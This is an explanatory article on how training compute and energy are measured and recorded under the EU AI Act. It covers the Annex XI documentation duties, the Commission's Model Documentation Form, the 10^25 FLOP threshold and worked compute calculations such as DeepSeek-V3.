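# Training compute and energy figures in EU AI Act documentation and in voluntary model disclosures

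## What training compute and energy figures measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence model. Training energy is the electricity that those computers, and usually the building that houses them, consume during training. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to record both. A provider is the company or other body that places such a model on the EU market under its own name. *Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

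Training compute and energy figures may appear in two places. The first is the technical documentation that the Act requires from model providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers computational resources and energy consumption, and providers give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The public does not see it. The second is a model card, system card or technical report that a developer publishes voluntarily when it releases a model. Many of these documents give neither figure. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) had direct data on processor hours for only 15% of the models listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

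### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each token takes more arithmetic when the model has more parameters, so the total number of operations grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which needed about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

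Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each typically one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent large training runs at around 10^26 operations and calculates that if everyone on Earth did one operation per second, finishing such a run would take about 400 million years.

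FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, which stands for floating-point operations per second (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOPS measures a machine's speed, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Nvidia's H100 processor, which many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOPS.

A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU) running for one hour, so 1,000 GPUs running for ten days use 240,000 GPU-hours. Developers who publish anything about a training run often publish this figure, since they are billed by the GPU-hour. Converting GPU-hours to floating-point operations (FLOP) requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, gives 20% to 60% as the usual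 utilisation range for language models. Chips lose the rest while data moves through memory or while one calculation waits for the result of another. In the Commission's own example, 370,000 H100 GPU-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, the same GPU-hours would yield half as many operations.

The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software reports is usually the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. A compute calculation needs a different figure, the share of its peak speed that the chip reached. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still reach only 40% of its peak speed.

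### Counting electricity

Watts measure power, the rate at which a device uses electricity, and watt-hours measure energy, the total amount it has used. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 1,000 of them at full power use one megawatt-hour (MWh, a million watt-hours) in about 86 minutes. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 MWh. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) puts the energy used by the GPUs that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at almost 1,300 MWh, about as much electricity as 1,450 American homes use in a month.

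Most training energy figures are calculated rather than metered. The technical report for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model from Switzerland, gives an unusually frank account of its calculation. It multiplies roughly 2 million logged GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts per processor module to get 1.1 GWh. The report states that this figure excludes later training stages, evaluation, trial runs and idle time, among other things. The project's total allocation was 9 million GPU-hours, which the report converts to about 5 GWh. Either figure can fairly be reported as the model's electricity use.

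Data centres use electricity for cooling and lose some in distribution, on top of what their computing equipment uses. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. If the computers use 100 MWh and the whole site uses 120 MWh, the PUE is 1.2. Typical values run from 1.1 to 1.6, and *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites an industry average of 1.58 for 2023. The choice of PUE can change an energy estimate considerably. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which assesses the project behind the speech model Moshi, gives a total of 4.60 GWh with a PUE of 1.10 and 5.86 GWh with a PUE of 1.40, with everything else held the same. PUE can also vary at a single site, as it did with the outside temperature in ten days of readings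 at one data centre reported in *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026).

PUE also doesn't count the power used by the rest of the server as overhead, though newcomers tend to assume it does. "Computing equipment" means the whole server and its network, including the ordinary processors, memory and fans. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts GPUs at only about 40% of the power that an AI data centre draws. Multiplying the GPUs' electricity by the PUE therefore adds the cooling but leaves out the other computing equipment.

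### Why one figure does not give the other

Compute and energy rise together, but they are different quantities. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the electricity it uses depends on the chip that performs it and the data center that houses the chip.

The table compares two GPUs a developer could choose for a training run of exactly 10^23 FLOP, Nvidia's H100 and its older A100. The peak speeds and 50% utilisation come from the European Commission's examples, and the rated powers come from *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). The other rows are calculated from these figures. For simplicity, they count GPUs at full rated power and ignore the rest of the server.

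| The same 10^23 FLOP | On A100s | On H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 3.00 × 10^14 | 9.89 × 10^14 |
| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W |
| GPU-hours at 50% utilisation | 185,000 | 56,000 |
| Electricity for the GPUs | 74 MWh | 39 MWh |
| With a PUE of 1.1 | 81 MWh | 43 MWh |
| With a PUE of 1.5 | 111 MWh | 59 MWh |

The number of operations is the same in every cell, but electricity use ranges from 43 to 111 MWh. The newer chip draws more power but uses less energy because it finishes much sooner. GPU-hours are also misleading unless the reader knows which chip was used, because 185,000 hours on the older chip do the same work as 56,000 on the newer one.

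Number formats widen the gap between compute and energy figures. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and Erben and colleagues note that the shorter format typically doubles the speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to 8 bits reports the same FLOP but probably uses less electricity.

The same chips in the same building can use different amounts of energy to do the same work. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* reports a test in which a trained model was spread over eight GPUs instead of two. It produced text no faster, and the energy used by the active GPUs rose by a factor of 2.33. The test involved running a model rather than training one, but chips also use energy while they wait during training.

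Any ratio used to convert training compute to energy also becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a ratio taken from a 2023 model will overstate the electricity used to train a 2026 model. This matters because the Act allows a provider that does not know its energy use to base the figure on its compute.

### Training and inference

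Everything so far concerns making a model. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, also uses compute and electricity. By Ostrovsky's numbers, one chatbot reply takes somewhat more than 10^14 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations equals roughly a trillion replies. A service with a billion users reaches that total after a thousand replies per user. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference, with inference's share expected to grow.

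The energy used to train a model and the energy used per chatbot reply are not interchangeable measures, though public discussion often conflates them. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply from a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. The final training run of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year.

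Training and inference are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because developers increasingly have one model write text on which another model then trains. Generating that text is technically inference, but it is done as part of training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing compute thresholds attach duties only to training compute, not to inference.

### Why anyone wants the figures

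Regulators want compute figures mainly as a rough proxy for what a model can do. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors in predicting text. But compute only loosely predicts average scores across many tasks, and it hardly predicts performance on a single task. The relationship also changes over time, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. A modest amount of additional compute at the end of training can also have a disproportionate effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on that stage and gained a large improvement in reasoning. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and uses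 it because nothing better is as easy to estimate.

Two legal thresholds use that proxy. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's Guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is indicative, with exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. The EU AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class with systemic risk. Providers of models in this class must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Compute for this threshold is cumulative and includes some work beyond the training run itself, such as generating private synthetic data. Under the table's assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million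 H100 GPU-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 H100s.

A training run at the Act's compute threshold was very large when legislators settled on the figure in 2023. Frontier runs are now about ten times larger. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Erben and colleagues had already recommended 10^26. The case for raising the threshold is strong if the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, but better methods are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of ability. The Act's text does not settle which aim should take priority.

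The AI Act sets a classification threshold for training compute, 10^25 FLOP, but none for energy. Energy figures serve other purposes. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, traces the duty to document energy use to environmental protection, one of the Act's aims, and cites an estimate that data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2024. Grid planners are more immediately concerned with power. Epoch AI, in work with the American research institute EPRI, expects the largest single training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. To estimate power from a training total in megawatt-hours, planners also need the dates of the run, because the same total can come from a heavy load over one month or a light one over six.

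Anyone who has to produce or judge a training compute or energy figure needs to know what a provider must record, who may read it, how to calculate compute and energy, and what to report when nobody metered the electricity. They also need to know what voluntary model cards contain and how outsiders estimate what the cards omit. It is harder to determine whether a filed figure, a published figure and an outside estimate for the same model can be compared, and what regulators gain from figures that the public never sees.

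## What the AI Act requires to be recorded, and who may see it

The duty to record training compute and energy begins when a provider places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company does this when it offers its own AI system, such as a chatbot, with the model built in, even if it keeps the model itself in-house. The duty does not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes its products do not depend on, provided that the use does not affect people's rights and the model does not carry systemic risk.

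### The two items in Annex XI

Article 53(1)(a) obliges the provider to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, ready to hand over if the AI Office or a national competent authority asks for it. National competent authorities are the regulators that member states appoint to apply the Act. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the Commission's own copy of the provision, refers to Annex XI for the minimum contents. Two points in that annex, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces it, concern compute and energy:

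- Point 2(d) covers the computational resources used to train the model, the training time and "other relevant details related to the training".
- Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model".

A provider that does not know its model's energy consumption may base the figure on information about the computational resources used. The Act has no equivalent fallback for a provider that does not know its compute.

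Point 2(d) mentions the number of floating-point operations only as an example, so a provider could argue from the Act's text alone that GPU-hours are enough. Point 2(e) does not specify whether the energy consumption "of the model" covers training, inference or both.

Annex XI requires the documentation to contain at least the listed information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The Act gives no scale for applying this qualification. The more natural reading is that small providers may give less detail, since "at least" would mean little if they could omit whole items. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture, but nothing further on compute or energy. Providers must therefore supply the same two entries, on compute and energy, for a frontier model as for a model just above 10^23 FLOP.

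A briefing by the law firm White & Case, *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, lists energy consumption among the factors that can lead to a model being classified as having systemic risk.

### What downstream providers receive

Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model are entitled to a separate set of information under Article 53(1)(b). *Annex XII* lists the minimum this information must cover, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include training compute or energy.

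Downstream providers cannot easily work out the training compute from the information they receive. They would need the number of both parameters and training tokens, and Annex XII, unlike Annex XI, leaves out the number of data points. A company that wants to report the footprint of the AI services it buys has no right under these provisions to the model's training energy figure, and would have to get it by contract or from a published source.

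### The Form, field by field

Annex XI sets no units and no level of precision. Those come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) asks signatories to complete the documentation by the time they place a model on the market. Signatories must update it when relevant facts change and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's market release. They must also check its quality and protect it from unintended alteration.

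Signatories can meet this commitment by completing the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* (the Form). Each field has tick boxes that show whether it is intended for the AI Office, national competent authorities or downstream providers. The table lists the fields related to compute and energy.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight size bands | The same size band |
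| Amount of training, testing and validation data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, each to at least one significant figure | One of four bands, from under one month to over six | Nothing |
| Training compute | FLOP, at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| How the provider obtained the compute figure | Description | Description | Nothing |
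| Training energy | MWh, at least two significant figures | MWh, at least two significant figures | Nothing |
| How the provider obtained the energy figure | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Inference compute | FLOP for a benchmark task, at least two significant figures | FLOP for a benchmark task, at least two significant figures | Nothing |
| Task and hardware behind the inference figure | Description | Description | Nothing |

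A hardware day is one processor running for one day. The Form gives 4 × 10^5 A100 days as an example, which is 9.6 million GPU-hours. Because providers list hardware days by type of chip, the AI Office can learn which types of processor ran and for how long. The figures are given to only one significant figure, so an entry of 1 × 10^5 could stand for anything from 95,000 to just under 150,000 hardware days.

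The difference in precision matters most for compute. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office would see that number, but a national authority would see only 10^25, which could also be the entry for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Form also doesn't specify whether to round, so 8 × 10^24 might appear as 10^24 or 10^25, which are on different sides of a legal threshold. In practice this should do little harm, because the European Commission alone enforces model providers' duties, and national authorities do not decide which models carry systemic risk.

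National authorities officially get the compute only to an order of magnitude, but they are due the energy figure in full. This is odd, because an authority that has the energy to two significant figures and a description of the method that names the chip could probably estimate the compute more closely. The estimate would be inexact, since the electricity for the same compute differed by a factor of about 2.6 between the two chips compared earlier, and real training runs vary more.

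Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the "number of parameters", but the Form gives them only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion.

A provider that cannot estimate its training energy because a supplier withholds critical information may enter "N/A" and must say what is missing.

Providers choose their own methods for both figures and describe them. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". The Form's instructions on method apply only if there is no such act. Preparatory work on energy measurement is under way. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a Commission consultation on measuring the energy AI consumes in both training and use, which is meant to inform a measurement framework and possibly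 an energy label for AI.

### The inference field asks for computation

The Form has a heading for energy consumption "during training and inference", but under it the provider enters energy only for training. For inference, the provider enters the number of floating-point operations the model needs for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and names the hardware it used.

In a footnote, Oliver and Bommasani explain that the "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI includes inference, but that inference energy depends on more than the model, so the Form asks only for the part that depends on the model alone. The argument has some force, because a training run happens once, on hardware that the provider can identify, whereas the finished model may run for years on many kinds of machine, including customers' machines. But calculating total inference energy from a count of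 operations for one task would also require the efficiency of the hardware and the number of requests, and the Form collects neither for the model's actual use.

In *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), Ebert, Alder and colleagues read Annex XI more narrowly than the Code does, taking its energy item to cover only the development phase. They regard the omission of inference as a significant gap because inference often uses far more energy over a model's life. They proposed treating the computational resources needed for inference as part of the technical information that providers owe regulators and downstream companies. They also wanted companies that deploy models to disclose how many inferences they run, for example as a monthly total.

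The Code adopts part of this idea. Regulators can obtain the figure for the compute used on a benchmark task, but downstream providers do not receive it, even though they have to buy the computing power.

### Regulators must ask, and must keep the answer confidential

The provider keeps the completed Form, and the AI Office or a national authority sees a field only after a request. A "filed" figure may therefore never have left the provider's records. Under the Code, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only items strictly necessary for the regulator's task at that time. Signatories must publish contact details for requests, and the AI Office sets the deadline for a reply.

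The Act names both the AI Office and national authorities as recipients, but under the Code, national authorities must request information through the AI Office. This mainly applies when a national authority is checking a high-risk AI system (one used in a sensitive area such as hiring or medical devices) that one company built on another company's model. The procedure is based on *Article 75* (copied at compliance-ai-h.pages.dev), which requires the authority to make all appropriate efforts to get the information before asking the AI Office. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

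Training energy will seldom meet that test. As Ebert and colleagues point out, providers of high-risk systems must document the computational resources they used in development but have no explicit duty to document energy. An authority seems unlikely to need the underlying model's energy use to judge the system built on it, so the tick for national authorities in the energy field may have little practical effect.

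Article 53(7) places whatever a regulator obtains under the confidentiality rules of Article 78. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, a law firm's copy of the article, lists intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets among the interests that authorities must protect. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds public and national security. *Article 78* also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, which could include compute and energy figures, with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

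These rules bind the people who receive the figures and do not stop a provider from publishing its own. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing all or part of the documented information. The only document Article 53 requires a provider to publish is a summary of the model's training content.

Ebert and colleagues describe a separate rule in the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires operators of data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to publish energy data every year. An outsider can therefore look up the energy consumption of a European data centre, but not that of a model trained inside it. The directive provides no data for a model trained in Texas or Virginia, though the AI Act's documentation duty still applies if the provider offers the model in the EU.

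### What Parliament had proposed

The energy item is what remains of a more ambitious proposal. According to Ebert and colleagues, the Commission's first draft, of April 2021, barely mentioned the environment, apart from AI's possible benefits for the climate and some voluntary commitments. The Council, which represents member state governments, kept that narrow approach in December 2022.

The European Parliament's June 2023 position went much further. It included environmental principles for AI development, mandatory reporting of energy and resource consumption, and sustainability risk assessments for foundation models (then the common term for large general-purpose models). It also called for preferential funding for environmentally friendly AI and for Commission guidance on measuring environmental impact.

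In the final negotiations, the three institutions dropped several of these amendments, including the environmental principles and the explicit sustainability assessments. They kept a duty to document energy use, but only authorities may see the documentation. The final Act has no similar duty for water use, which Ebert and colleagues also count as a gap. They argue that some of Parliament's intent survives indirectly, because Article 1 names environmental protection among the Act's aims and providers of models with systemic risk should therefore assess environmental risks too. This reading is contestable because the negotiators removed the explicit requirement. Even if the reading is correct, the Act would not require providers to report the results in detail.

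### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts some openly released models from the documentation duty. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters and information on the architecture and how to use the model. In its Guidelines, the European Commission also treats a lack of monetisation as a condition.

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption does not have to produce the documentation in Annex XI or Annex XII, so it has no duty to record compute or energy in this form. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. The usual justification for the exemption is that open models already disclose a good deal. Ebert and colleagues object that providers do not have to disclose energy consumption to qualify, so the exemption removes the requirement to record energy without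 replacing it.

The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, which are identified mainly by their cumulative training compute. Developers of large open models therefore need to estimate compute to find out whether they are exempt from documenting it, but they have no similar reason to estimate energy.

Companies also modify open models. If a company modifies a model enough to become a provider itself, the Code limits its documentation to the modification. Its compute and energy entries would then cover only its own additional training, and the original run may be undocumented if the original model was exempt. The Form has a field for naming the original model if that model was already on the market.

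### Signatories and non-signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps providers meet are binding. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance another way.

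xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency duties by "alternative adequate means". The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Meta as the most notable company to have declined to sign, and lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among major Chinese developers that had not signed as of January 2026.

Non-signatories must still document the Annex XI information if their models are on the EU market and no exemption applies, but they have not committed to the Form's units, its precision of two significant figures or its ten-year retention period. A non-signatory could in principle document compute to the nearest order of magnitude, or energy in a unit other than megawatt-hours, and the Commission would have to judge whether that was adequate.

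Oliver and Bommasani state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. However, a provider that followed a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would be legally presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duty. The Act allows providers to rely on codes until such a standard appears.

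### Dates and fines

The duties took effect in stages:

- **2 August 2025:** Providers that place a new general-purpose model on the market from this date must have the documentation ready.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers began. They include formal requests for information and fines.
- **2 August 2027:** The European Commission gives this as the date from which the Act applies to general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

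Providers of many well-known models therefore do not yet have to produce a record. Grok 4, for instance, came out in July 2025. If it reached the EU market that month, xAI has until August 2027 to document it. White & Case expected this grace period to encourage companies to launch models before the cut-off. Because of the grace period, providers may also have to reconstruct compute and energy figures for training runs that ended years earlier.

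The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the infringement must be intentional or negligent. Grounds for a fine include breaching the Act's relevant provisions, failing to comply with a request for information, and supplying information that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading". A provider could be liable for a careless energy estimate even if it replied on time. The Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The provider has a right to be heard before any fine, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still prefers to start with technical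 dialogue with providers.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The Omnibus did not change what providers must record about compute and energy. It left Articles 53, 78 and 101, Annexes XI and XII, and the August 2027 date for older models unchanged. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages, and there are none in Article 53. The Omnibus does amend an "Article 53", but it is in the EU's civil aviation regulation. The Commission's page on the Code still presents the July 2025 version and mentions no revision.

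The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding decision on how EU law applies. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. In explaining the change, the European Parliament and Council describe codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirm that they give no presumption of conformity. This position was already in the Code, but it now also appears in the preamble to a regulation.

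The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. For systems in sensitive areas such as employment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For those in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Checking such systems is the main reason the Code gives for national authorities to request information about a model. National requests for compute figures are therefore likely to be rare until these requirements apply, and until then the AI Office will be the only regulator with much reason to request them.

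The Commission can change the duty without a new law. Its power to prescribe measurement methods lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also amend Annexes XI and XII on the same terms in light of technological developments, which might allow it to add an energy figure to the information that downstream providers receive.

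## Calculating training compute

An annex to the Commission's July 2025 Guidelines explains how to calculate training compute. Companies can use it to check their models against the thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and against a relative threshold that applies when they modify someone else's model. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Form lets providers choose their method, so the annex is also the natural starting point for filling in the compute field. The Guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

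### What counts

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This covers pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data) and any later training that changes the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model belongs in that class, the Commission uses a cumulative amount, in which the provider should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

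The largest addition is usually the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is model-generated training data that the public cannot access. The provider counts all the forward passes that generated the data, including data it later discarded. A forward pass is one run of data through a model without changing its parameters. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

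Under the Commission's rule, a provider that builds a model by merging several models or starting from an older one also counts the compute used to train those earlier models. Merging ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would therefore bring the total to 10^26 FLOP. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model when a developer combines several as separate parts of one model, because ability does not increase in proportion to the combined compute. They concede that a developer could then hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule prevents this but may overstate what the merged model can do.

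The two definitions can give different totals for the same model. Suppose a provider uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for parameter updates and 0.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The cumulative total is 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so the model's training compute is 9 × 10^24. If the synthetic data took 1.5 × 10^24 instead, the cumulative total would be 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so all of it would count as training compute. A provider near the threshold therefore has to calculate the cumulative total, even if it ends up using only the figure for parameter updates.

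Training compute may also keep accumulating after a model's release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, notes that in the Commission's view, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, whether before or after market release. Compute from later training would then seem to count toward the same total, although the Act's preamble describes cumulative compute as work done "prior to deployment".

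### What stays out of the cumulative total

The annex lists six kinds of compute that a provider need not count, and warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

| Compute left out | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Only the training on that data counts |
| Evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other pure diagnostics | More thorough testing adds nothing |
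| Exploratory research and failed experiments | The total can be far below the project's computing bill |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another | A small model can learn from a very large one and keep a small total |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score another model's answers | The cost of building the scorer disappears |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Up to about a quarter of the operations the chips performed drop out |

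During a forward pass, the chips produce intermediate results, called activations, which they need again when they adjust the parameters. Storing activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Recomputing all the activations adds another forward pass, which takes two more. The chips then perform about eight operations per parameter for each token, but the provider counts only six because it leaves out the recomputation.

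Distillation can matter much more. If a parent model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its student took 5 × 10^23, the student's total excludes the parent's training, which is 99% of the two models' combined training compute. But if the parent generates private training text for the student, the provider should count those forward passes as synthetic data generation. The Commission can also designate a capable student as a systemic-risk model, whatever its compute.

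The hardest distinction is between discarded data and failed experiments in generating data, because the compute used for the first counts and the compute used for the second does not. A provider that generates 100 batches of synthetic text and discards 90 could describe the 90 as rejected samples or as failed experiments. The annex's reasoning suggests that the discarded batches count if they helped the provider select the data it kept, but not if staff only learned from them what to avoid.

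### The two formulas

A provider may use any method that is accurate enough. The annex describes two, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of processors, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one processor in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. If the number of processors changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If the processors are of different types, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

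The annex's Model H is a language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. GPU-hours already combine N and L, so the calculation is:

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The annex prints 6.5 × 10^23. The 0.5 is the assumed utilisation.

The architecture method needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

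P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations each parameter needs per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication by the parameter and an addition to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Erben and colleagues point out that frozen parameters need only four operations in total, because the chips skip the step that would update them.

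The annex's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. The annex's Model G processed a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

Comparing the two methods casts doubt on the compute figure for Model H. The model has one billion parameters, so under the architecture formula it would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The annex does not give Model H's token count. The true utilisation may have been far below 50%, or the GPU-hours may have included other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. The Commission's example shows why a provider should try both formulas when it can.

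The Commission limits the architecture formula to "some dense large language models". A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The annex calls a model large if it has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. This excludes almost no models, because a twelfth of a one-million-token input is about 83,000, and general-purpose models typically have billions of parameters. The annex should probably compare the width of the model's layers, rather than its parameter count, with that twelfth. Input length matters because the formula omits attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, which takes more computation as the input grows. The error is often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Only about 5% of that model's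 training used very long inputs, whereas a developer that trains mostly on long documents would need the detailed count.

The architecture method suits forecasts, since a developer knows the planned model size and token count before training starts. Providers need forecasts because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. The hardware method suits finished runs. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. However, GPU-hours do not separate counted work from excluded work, so a provider that evaluates its model on its training cluster needs logs that distinguish the two.

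### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is useful for practice because its developer, DeepSeek, published nearly all the inputs, though the model is well behind the current frontier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

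V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of it consists of small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to eight of 256 experts, plus one more that every token uses. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token.

With active parameters, the architecture formula gives:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

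With all parameters, it gives:

6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first result is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, and the second is six times the threshold. The first is correct because an expert that does not process a token performs no operations on it. But the annex defines P as the total number of parameters, so a reader who overlooks that the formula is for "dense" models will get the second. For other architectures, the annex gives a more general rule, which is to multiply the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues state explicitly that only active parameters count for mixture-of-experts models.

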